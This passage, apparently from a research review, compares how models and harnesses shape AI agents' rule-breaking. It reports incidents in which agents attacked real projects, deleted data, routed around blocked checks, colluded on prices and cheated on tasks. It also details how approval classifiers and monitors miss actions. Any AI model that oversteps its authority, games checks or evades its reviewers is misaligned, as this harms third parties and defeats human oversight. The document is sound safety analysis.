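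A simpler comparison uses the model's own reports. Okcu and colleagues asked the model about the same grid in separate passes, and in three cases it correctly reported a wall in the direction it had chosen to move. Three examples are too few to establish a rate, but a related measurement gave a similar result. The researchers tracked which action the model favoured as it reasoned, and it switched from a best action to a worse one 161 times. In 66 of these switches, all six of its answers about the current state remained correct.

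These are beliefs about walls and keys, so the model did not break a promise. The study is still relevant to the company's deletion. The planner's input lacked the subscription status. Adding it might have saved the 1,900 paying accounts, but a model can report a fact correctly and still act against it.

### A question and an attack from the same summary

The strongest current models rarely failed Lumen-bench, where each request was short and openly unethical, but results have been different on long, difficult tasks. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of those ten runs were among the 43 that used Claude Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network.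 The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. It also planted hidden instructions for other people's coding assistants. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

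A defender of the system view could readily blame the harness, which had replaced the long history of the run with a summary that called real people "personas". The summary was misleading in much the same way as the company's memory note.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this suspected cause in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced its misleading words with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets and that an attack would affect real people. From each version, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tool results or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

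After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it continued to attack. Even with all 16 clarifications, it kept attacking in all 25 runs. The misleading words in the summary therefore cannot explain why the attack continued, although they may have helped to start it.

Five other models (Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also frequently attacked in situations where they had said that attacking would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack, but it more often reasoned that someone might be testing its alignment, which may partly explain why. The result also depends on the question, since only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

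Mythos 5 also changed its answers during the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues asked it the same questions after every turn of the runs with 16 clarifications, and it increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated. The evidence did not support this change. Another model, which reviewed only the tool results, judged that they were evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, and evidence for a link in one. Mythos 5 often cited the project's instruction file for Claude as evidence, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", and Anthropic found a similar bias in its own incidents. The say-do gap narrowed during the attack only because the model's answers moved towards its actions.

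To test whether the incident was isolated, the team also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges with other outside targets. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. As with Lumen-bench, models in the same harness behaved very differently. But GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate is weak evidence of what it would do on a real network.

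### Objecting first and acting anyway

In the replays, a researcher had to ask for the model's judgment. Claude Fable 5 apparently gave its judgment without being asked while running a simulated business for Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in such roles. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that the model called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then pursued it under the label "market stabilization".

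Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8. These figures count only cartels, so they do not show how often the model's words and actions conflicted. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed price floors.

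Fable 5 condemned the practice before taking part in it, so its objection was not a second thought, as a refusal after a forbidden query might be. Its objection also applied "even in a simulation", which ruled out the best excuse in advance.

In one run in *Mind the GAP*, a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play an "evil confidant" who ignores security rules. In its reasoning, the model recognized the trick and decided not to go along with it. It then requested four live passwords and keys. Its excuse this time was that it could "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". The access controls did block the requests. A keyword search put 87% of Claude's unsafe runs in the same category, where the model acknowledges the risk and acts anyway, but Cartagena and Teixeira regard the classification as exploratory.

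This pattern starts in the model but causes harm through the system. The company's approval rule let every command through, presumably because someone trusted the planner's model to be careful. If the model also relied on the approval rule to stop improper commands, nobody would check them.

### What the rest of the system still explains

The evidence shows that a say-do gap does not always come from joining several parts together. It does not show that a model has one fixed set of values that its actions contradict. In the replays, the separate question was a new call with a different context. Both calls included the same summary, but in one the model was asked whether an attack would hurt someone, and in the other it had to continue the task. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm. In the others, the judgment that the attack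 was harmful appeared only when a researcher asked for it.

A defender of the model view can reply that people also say one thing and do another. A driver may agree over dinner that speeding is dangerous, then speed the next morning without thinking about it, and we still say that one person did both. This reply is somewhat persuasive here, because both inputs contained all the relevant facts. It is less persuasive for the company's chat answer, which came from a call with very different input. A defender of the system view can't use the new-call objection against Lumen-bench or the price-fixing case, because the words and actions in each came from the same session.

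Even a very small harness also affects how often a model acts badly. The table shows, for each model in *Mind the GAP*, the share of runs in which it attempted no forbidden call under each of three versions of the instructions.

| Model | No added instruction | Told to check authorisation | Told to use tools freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
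| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

A few sentences from the developer changed GPT-5.2's result by 57 percentage points. Claude's lead is partly due to low tool use, since it made no tool calls in 74% of runs with no added instruction. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models were safe only 11% to 24% of the time. DeepSeek's odd result also came from lower tool use, as it made fewer calls of every kind when told to use tools freely.

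Text inserted in the middle of a task can have just as strong an effect. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the model's reasoning stating that its second-choice direction was correct. The model switched to that direction every time if it had given the direction it would otherwise have chosen a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time even when that probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed its preference only 9.6% of the time.

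Even Mythos 5 usually refrained from attacking when Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to the summary that explicitly told it not to attack the maintainers and to undo what it had already done. It attacked in 3 of 25 runs instead of all 25. The 16 clarifications did not stop the attacks. They had described the harm but left the attack on the summary's list of next steps, so the model's input contained both a reason to stop and a plan to continue.

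The company could run the same kind of replay on its own agent. It would copy the input that led to the planner's final deletion command, add the subscription status, and run it many times on a practice database. In some runs it would ask the model whether the deletion is authorised, and in others it would let the task continue. If the model stops in both cases, the missing fact probably caused the deletion. If the model answers that the deletion is unauthorised and then deletes the accounts anyway, including the subscription status in the subagent's report would not have protected the customers.

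## How much the harness changes behaviour

Cartagena and Teixeira's results varied with both the model and its instructions. Researchers can measure how much the model and the harness each contribute by changing one while keeping the other fixed. Someone who thinks the model is the actor would expect behaviour to change mainly with the model, while someone who thinks the whole system is the actor would expect it to depend on the combination of model and harness.

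### Two models in two harnesses

Suppose the company tries two models, A and B, in two harnesses, X and Y. Harness X repeats the rule against unauthorised deletion before every command, while Y states it once at the start of a long session. The company runs each combination 500 times on a practice database and counts the runs that end in an unauthorised deletion.

| | Harness X | Harness Y | Average |
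|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 20% | 11% |
| Model B | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| Average | 6% | 40% | |

On average, model B has a violation rate 24 points higher than A's (35 − 11), and harness Y has a rate 34 points higher than X's (40 − 6). But neither average describes a change the company could actually make. Replacing A with B adds 8 points in harness X and 40 points in harness Y. The difference between those two effects is called the interaction:

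(60 − 20) − (10 − 2) = 32 points

Moving from X to Y adds 18 points for A and 50 for B.

Now suppose the company started with A in X and ended with B in Y, and its violation rate rose by 58 points. The model's share of that rise has two correct values, depending on which change we count first. Changing the model first adds 8 points and then changing the harness adds 50, so the model's share is 14%. Changing the harness first adds 18 points and then changing the model adds 40, so the model's share is 69%.

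The 32-point interaction arises only when model B runs in harness Y, and the table gives no basis for attributing those points to the model or the harness. The two averages add up to 58, which would make the model's share 24/58, or 41%, but that figure arbitrarily assigns half of the interaction to each.

Any such share also depends on what the company chose to compare. If Y had been nearly identical to X, the harness would have seemed to contribute almost nothing. The size of the interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. Harness Y multiplies A's violation rate by 10 and B's by 6, so A is more sensitive in relative terms. But Y multiplies the odds of a violation (the chance of a violation divided by the chance of none) by 12.25 for A and 13.5 for B, so on that scale the interaction nearly disappears.

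In the table, Model A does better than B in both harnesses, so the company should prefer A whichever harness it keeps. This stable order supports the view that the model is the actor. If the order reversed between harnesses, nobody could say which model was safer without naming the harness.

### Six models, four configurations

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) made this kind of comparison with six models and four configurations. He collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112 after exclusions. The questions came from four sets of standard tests covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

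The baseline was a single call to the model. In the ReAct loop, the model reasoned, could use a simple tool such as a calculator, and then continued. In the multi-agent configuration, another call to the same model criticised the draft answer, and the model could then revise it once. In map-reduce, one call split the question into sub-questions, separate worker calls answered them, and a final call combined the results.

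The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time in the baseline, 75.1% in the ReAct loop and 75.0% with the critic. Both differences from the baseline fall within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating configurations as equivalent. Under map-reduce the figure fell to 68.6%, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

Part of that loss came from how the test worked. Three of the four test sets were multiple-choice, but the worker calls seldom received the answer options. Only eight of 423 sampled worker inputs contained any sign of them. The final call received the options but had to choose among them using answers from workers that usually had not received them.

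Gringras checked this explanation by adding the options to every worker's input, with an instruction to consider them, and rerunning 200 questions on five models. This recovered 91% of the loss for Claude Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. Across all five, 103 of 173 lost safe answers came back. The missing options therefore explain most of the loss for some models but not all. The cause of the rest is unknown, partly because the added text changed the workers' instructions as well as their information.

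A researcher measuring a model's values can fairly call the recovered part an artefact, but it would still affect anyone who used map-reduce for real multiple-choice questions, much as the missing subscription status affected the company's agent.

Some individual models also changed much more than the average. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the overall rate of independent answers by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The harness in the invented example made both models worse by different amounts, whereas map-reduce made one model worse and another better, and the two effects almost cancelled out.

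Gringras found that the type of harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of test set. These figures describe average effects across the models and tests in the study, so they can hide large effects in particular cases. A company that had moved Opus 4.6 into the map-reduce harness would have seen a much larger change than the 0.5% figure suggests.

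Gringras found a possible reason for the decline in Opus 4.6. When Opus 4.6 split up a question, its sub-questions included the user's politics, values or opinions about half the time, compared with about a quarter for Llama 4. Opus 4.6 gave an independent answer in 18.7% of the cases with these details and 46.0% of those without. The details may have made the workers more likely to agree with the user. However, this analysis was exploratory, and the final call always received the full question, including the user's opinions.

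### Instructions and the format of the question

In the main study, Gringras could not separate the effect of a harness's procedure from that of its instructions. In a further experiment, he used the same chain of four calls throughout and changed only the instructions for reviewing the answer. With minimal instructions, the chain changed accuracy on the bias test by less than four points for every model. Forceful instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 points for Mistral Large 2.

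Most of the lost accuracy was on questions that the passage did answer. The six models replied that the answer was unknown on 31.6% of those questions, up from 9.4%. But forceful instructions to look for common misconceptions raised all six models' scores on the truthfulness test. So the wording of the instructions mattered more than the extra calls, and a warning that helped with one problem made another worse.

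The format of a question also mattered. Opus 4.6 resisted sycophancy in 42.1% of multiple-choice answers and 75.0% of open-ended answers to matching questions. Some of this gap may come from the scoring, because Gringras checked the multiple-choice answers against a key and had another model judge the open-ended ones. Still, a company that asks about a model's values in a multiple-choice questionnaire could reach a different conclusion from one that asks open-ended questions, even before either builds an agent.

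These experiments are weak evidence about violations by working agents. The ReAct loop had only a calculator, a search over the question's own text and a scratchpad, so no model could have deleted anything important. The models used a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs. Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, also helped build the test software, but map-reduce still lowered safety by 5.6 points when Gringras excluded that model from the analysis.

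### A hundredfold drop from two changes

OpenAI reported a much larger effect in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident. It measured how often a model compromised systems outside the scope of a hacking exercise. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the production harness and system prompt of Codex could cut this rate to under 1% of the baseline, which used the lighter, more generic prompts that OpenAI normally gives research models in tests. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI describes the drop as more than a hundredfold but attributes it to the ChatGPT harness and prompt, so it is unclear which product it tested.

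OpenAI gives only the ratio, not the rates behind it. A fall from 40% to 0.3% and a fall from 1% to 0.005% would both leave the rate under 1% of the baseline, but the first would prevent about 40 violations in every hundred runs and the second fewer than one. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, closing loopholes in the test environment cut the rate at which agents exploited them by 87.7%, but this was a drop of only 5.7 percentage points, from roughly 6.5% to 0.8%.

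OpenAI also changed the prompt and the harness together. Codex's prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, which is close to what the evaluation measures. OpenAI has reported results for the generic prompt in the test harness and the Codex prompt in the Codex harness, but not for the other two combinations, so the separate effects of the prompt and the harness are unknown. Another company could quickly reproduce the improvement by copying the prompt if the prompt caused nearly all of it, but would be falsely reassured if the harness code did.

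Changing the prompt alone can change behaviour a lot. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks under three prompts, 1,518 runs in all. The baseline prompt had no instruction against cheating, the second told the model to solve the task legitimately, and the strictest listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure.

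The fourfold drop can't be used to divide OpenAI's result between the prompt and Codex's code, because the models, tasks and forbidden actions were different. Kouremetis does show that a prompt can have opposite effects on different models, so OpenAI would need to test the missing combinations for each model it wants to make claims about.

If OpenAI used the same weights in both conditions, its preliminary result supports the system view, because the prompt and the code are both outside the model. The result also partly supports the model view, since a written instruction can reduce attacks only if the model tends to follow it. It doesn't show whether another developer's model would respond as well to the same instruction.

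### When the order of the models changes

The strongest evidence against ranking models independently of their harness would be two models whose safety ranking reverses when the harness changes. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested for this with four models in five harnesses, using 156 cases about banks' rules of conduct for each combination. Averaged over the models, compliance ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1% across the harnesses.

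Qwen3.8 Flash Next was the most compliant of the four models when a reviewer checked the work, with 93.6% of cases correct, and the least compliant when it could see the bank's policy only by searching for it, with 82.1% correct. In the search harness, a rule could constrain an answer only if the model looked it up, which is Perrier and Bennett's worry about stored values that never become active. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash performed about equally well in all five harnesses.

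The test for differences between the models' responses to the harnesses gave p = 0.07, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur about 7% of the time if every model responded alike. The uncertainty ranges of neighbouring models also overlap. The reversal is therefore a reason to test more than one harness, but it does not establish the exact order of the models in any harness.

*HarnessRisk* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness against attacks and also found that the models' safety ranking changed with the harness. GLM-5.2 was the safest model in the Nanobot harness, while MiniMax M3 was the safest in OpenClaw and Hermes. Changing the harness could more than quadruple the rate of successful attacks on the same model. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) placed models in five harnesses built for scientific work. Some harnesses made the models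 more likely to comply with harmful requests, while others had little effect or made them less likely to comply.

*Boiling the Frog* (2026) defines what is being evaluated as a model, a harness and an environment together. This definition suits a company that needs to know whether one product is safe. But a developer choosing a model to train further may prefer one that does fairly well in many harnesses to one that does best in a single harness.

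### What harnesses do to coding agents

Harnesses also affect whether agents can finish their work. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compared two configurations of one coding harness. The first passed the whole conversation to the model in order. The second shortened older tool results as the context filled and responded when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With a context window of only 20,480 tokens, the agent solved 43 of 169 tasks under the first configuration and 72 under the second. With a much larger window, the two configurations gave similar results on two of the three test sets.

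Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. For each model, success rates differed by at most eight points across harnesses, but tokens used per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40. The types of failure also depended on the harness. With both models, for example, one harness tended to get stuck in idle loops, while another often reached its turn limit.

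These studies measure capability, so they are not direct evidence of whether an agent follows its rules. A harness that helps an agent finish a repair could equally help it finish an unauthorised deletion. The studies do show that harnesses that differ little on average in one measure can differ greatly in another, and that the choice of harness matters more when context space is limited and the code must select which text the model receives.

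### How much models differ

There is also strong evidence that models differ. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in the same harness, Codex, and each passed 97.2% of the tasks that measured only competence, but their rates of harm under attack differed by 39.3 percentage points. The difference in safety must therefore come largely from how their developers trained them.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched on 1 December 2026, compares more models. It reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting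 this. The table gives the rates for nine of the 20 models.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Neither Gray Swan's overview nor Faisal's article specifies whether all 20 models ran in the same harness. If they did, the table shows how the models differ in that harness. If each ran in its own developer's harness, the table compares products, and some of the variation may come from the prompts and code. The highest rate is about 79 times the lowest, but OpenAI's preliminary experiments produced a larger ratio without any reported change of model, so the size of the gap alone doesn't prove that the weights are responsible.

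Comparisons between models from the same developer are more informative because differences between developers' harnesses cannot explain the gaps, although a developer's own harness may change between releases. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, while the Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%, compared with 4.1% for Opus 5.5. The smaller gaps are weaker evidence, since the uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

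The rates cover only actions, so they do not measure the gap between what a system says and what it does. The ranking may not apply to other kinds of failure. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on a different test, which measures resistance to hidden instructions in the material an agent reads.

### Why the results diverge

Gringras found that two harnesses had almost no effect on average, while OpenAI reported a hundredfold effect from its own harness and prompt. Both can be right because the changes were so different. The ReAct loop left the question intact and added a few simple tools, such as a calculator, which has no bearing on whether an answer is biased. Codex's prompt, by contrast, addressed the behaviour that OpenAI was measuring.

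Other large effects appeared where a harness added or removed text directly relevant to the task. Map-reduce left out the answer options, and one of the banking harnesses did not provide the policy until the model searched for it. The coding harness made the most difference when the context window was too small to hold everything. This suggests that the number of parts in a harness matters less than whether the relevant text is included in the model call where a choice is made. This explanation comes from comparing separate studies, so it still needs a direct test.

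Long tasks can also magnify small differences in the chance of a violation at each step. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of breaking a rule at each step, independently of the other steps. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a better prompt cuts the chance per step to 0.01%, the chance over 100 steps falls to about 1%. Gringras scored one final answer to each question, whereas OpenAI's hacking exercises gave the model many opportunities to leave the permitted scope.

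The choice of model limits how much a harness can change behaviour. *ActBench* (2026) concludes that safety depends primarily on the model, because changing the model moved the rate of successful attacks by 84.3%, while changing the harness moved it less. But it compared the harnesses using DeepSeek V4 Pro, which behaved unsafely in at least 73.7% of malicious runs in every harness, so the harnesses could differ by at most 26.3 points.

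The comparison might have come out differently with a more capable model, since *V³AST-Bench* found that the choice of harness affects the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones. But a better harness can't make an already very safe model much safer. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of Gray Swan's runs, so a better harness could have lowered its rate by less than one percentage point, although a carelessly designed one might still raise it a lot.

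## What code, permissions and automatic approval decide

A carelessly designed harness can cause harm even with a very safe model, because several steps between a request and its effect don't involve a model. Before anyone used the company's maintenance agent, engineers decided what text the planner would receive, how its output would become a command, what would happen after an error, which password the database tool would use and which commands would run without a person's approval. Any of these choices can turn an acceptable output into a violation or prevent a bad output from doing damage.

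### From text to command

A model wrote the company's memory note, but code determined when it did so and what instructions it had about what to keep. The harness could have copied every approval and prohibition word for word and let the model condense only the rest. The note would then have kept the detail that the approval covered a practice copy.

A harness can also add facts without a request from any model. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code now checks the state of a code repository before running a command that could discard unsaved work, and shows the result to the model that reviews the command. The company's harness could similarly have counted the paying customers on any list before a deletion.

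Parsing is the step in which code converts a model's text into a command. Suppose the company's database tool has an optional field that names the database. The planner's model, working on the practice copy, leaves the field empty, and the harness fills in the default, the live database. The model's output is reasonable, but the result is a mass deletion. A cruder harness might run any text formatted as code, including a command the model had quoted as an example of what not to do.

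Code can also block a command when the reviewing model returns a verdict that the code cannot interpret. Claude Code does this, according to the blogger finisky's *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*. A harness that skipped malfunctioning checks would let the same command through.

### Five tries at a refusal

Suppose a model declines a dangerous request 90% of the time, and the harness treats a refusal as a failed attempt and asks again. If it makes five attempts in all and they are independent, the chance that the model proceeds at least once is

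1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

Allowing five attempts raises the violation rate from 10% to 41% without any change to the weights or the request. The engineer who chose that number may have been thinking only of network errors.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If the model always proceeds in a tenth of situations and never in the others, retrying leaves the rate at 10%. But a retry can also add pressure to proceed. If an instruction to correct the problem and try again doubles the chance of proceeding to 20% on each of the four later attempts, the chance that the model proceeds at least once becomes 1 − 0.9 × 0.8⁴, or about 63%.

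The company's loop retried after a database error rather than a refusal, but an error can also be a safeguard. In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a check stopped an agent from deploying software, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. The company's planner did much the same when it deleted the invoices that were blocking the deletion of the accounts.

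How long a harness lets an agent continue also matters. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the improvised message board they used to share exploits. Agents that were allowed more reasoning could also be more likely to join in. A limit on effort would have ended some of these runs before the agents started looking for a way out.

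### A token for web domains

An agent's credentials limit what its outputs can do. In the PocketOS deletion of April 2026, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using a token from a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave permission to delete live data.

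Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations. Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway did offer tokens limited to a single project, but conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Both agree that this token had far more access than its purpose required.

Railway's programming interface also had no confirmation step or delay. Someone who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletion through the programming interface was immediate. Another customer had lost a volume that way eleven days earlier, and a Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the recovery period applied only to the dashboard.

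The agent's request would have failed if its token had had narrower permissions, and Crane could have reversed the deletion if the 48-hour delay had applied. Neither change would have altered the model's output, which was bad because nobody had asked for a deletion and the agent had used a credential that nobody had given it for this job. Its instructions also included a rule against destructive commands, but Crane calls such prompts "advisory, not enforcing".

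The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That explanation came from a later model call answering its owner's question, so it is weak evidence of what produced the command. Crane put off the question of how much responsibility lay with the model and how much with the integration.

Shared credentials also caused trouble at OpenAI, where many test agents used one login for a service that supplied software packages. The agents could leave notes for one another there without exploiting any flaw, which is how the message board began. In late June, agents used a flaw in the service to turn the shared login into administrator access. OpenAI later removed the login from new research runs.

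### How people approve

The last check on an agent's action is often a person's approval. OpenAI offers three common approval policies for Codex. The agent can request approval before any command outside a trusted set, request it only when it needs to leave its sandbox (a restricted area that limits which files and networks it can reach), or never request it. Claude Code traditionally requested approval before running commands or changing files, and users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic. By August 2026, they accepted 97%.

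Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people were careless. Anthropic tested this more directly by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study and replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer with live customers.

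Users pay more attention to some decisions than to others. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Claude presents plans less often than commands, and users can more easily compare a plan with what they wanted.

Approval habits also change with experience. According to a Blockchain News report on a 2026 Anthropic study, new users approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to be shifting from approving actions in advance to supervising the agent as it works.

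Many people avoid approval requests by writing standing rules. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without individual approval. Anthropic puts rules that allow any command at 5%, and rules that allow everything run through an interpreter such as Python at another 43%. The second kind is nearly as broad, because a Python program can delete files or start other programs. The company's approval rule would not have been unusual.

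### A second model as the reviewer

In Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's auto-review, a model decides whether to approve actions. In auto mode, reading files and editing them inside the project folder need no review. Most other actions, including running shell commands and starting a subagent, go to a classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described the design. The classifier first gives a one-word answer and is instructed to err on the side of blocking at this stage. If the answer is to block, it reviews the action again with written reasoning, and the second answer replaces the first.

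The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's prose so that it cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because attackers can plant instructions in them. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse at catching overeager actions, which go beyond what the user authorised. But with both removed, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent got an identifier from a database or made it up.

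In Codex, the agent works inside its sandbox without review. When it asks to act outside the sandbox, a separate Codex agent approves or refuses the request. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that this reviewer sees tool results and the agent's visible updates, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up itself, but rarely does.

The error rates in the table come from Anthropic and from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

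| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Tool results | Hidden from reviewer | Relevant ones shown |
| Acceptable actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls | 0.9% of real requests that users had approved |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Other dangerous actions missed | 5.7% of synthetic attempts to send data out | 0.7% of synthetic cases of prompt injection |
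| Limit on blocked attempts | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |

The reviewers judged different cases, so these figures do not show which is better. The 17% is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 0.7% miss rate covers running hostile code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When Trębacz and colleagues added destructive deletions and data tampering, the miss rate rose to 9.8%, although they considered many of the additional missed actions too minor to block.

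They also describe a typical sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran unreviewed. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. The reviewer checked only about 7% of actions, so its effect depends heavily on where engineers set the sandbox's boundary.

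### Consent to a clean-up

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. In one case, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier counted this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

The company's employee also asked for a clean-up. Under Anthropic's rules, a request to clean up branches of code does not authorise deleting a batch of them, so auto mode might well have blocked the planner's command. It would have evaluated the command without the subagent's misleading summary, which described the accounts as inactive test accounts. Codex's reviewer would probably have received that summary and would have needed to query the database to find the error.

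Delegation makes consent harder to judge because, inside a subagent, the planner's task message replaces the user's request, so every task looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier both when an agent hands over a task and when the subagent reports back. The company's handover would have passed, since it was only a request for a list.

### Later tests of the reviewers

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89%). The testers, who had clicked through dozens of requests, caught only six that it missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the number blocked to 943. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is the better option but points out that it still let 11% through.

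Auto mode does worse on harder cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test with 128 ambiguous scenarios in which auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. Many of the missed actions were file edits inside the project, which the classifier does not check. Such edits can change settings that another program later uses, so the exemption for file edits mattered as much as the classifier's judgment.

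Another test separates the reviewer's contribution from the model's. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate without it was only 0.09%, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of the result. The reviewer contributed much more with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where auto-review reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a new version of auto-review.

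Both developers also ran their reviewers on records of their 2026 incidents, in which no such reviewer had been active. Anthropic found that auto mode would have denied 66% of Claude Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 7% of an internal research model's. The 7% figure was low partly because the run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, and Anthropic had instructed the classifier not to block such exercises.

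In limited reruns, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after an action was blocked, while Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was blocked again. If auto mode had an independent 17% chance of missing each overeager action, an agent that kept trying would get one through before three consecutive blocks 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). Anthropic saw Mythos 5 try only simple workarounds and expects that auto mode would have stopped it, but did not test this thoroughly.

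A different Anthropic monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when given the model's reasoning, which described the environment as simulated, and about 50% without that reasoning. This supports the choice to hide an agent's explanations from its reviewer.

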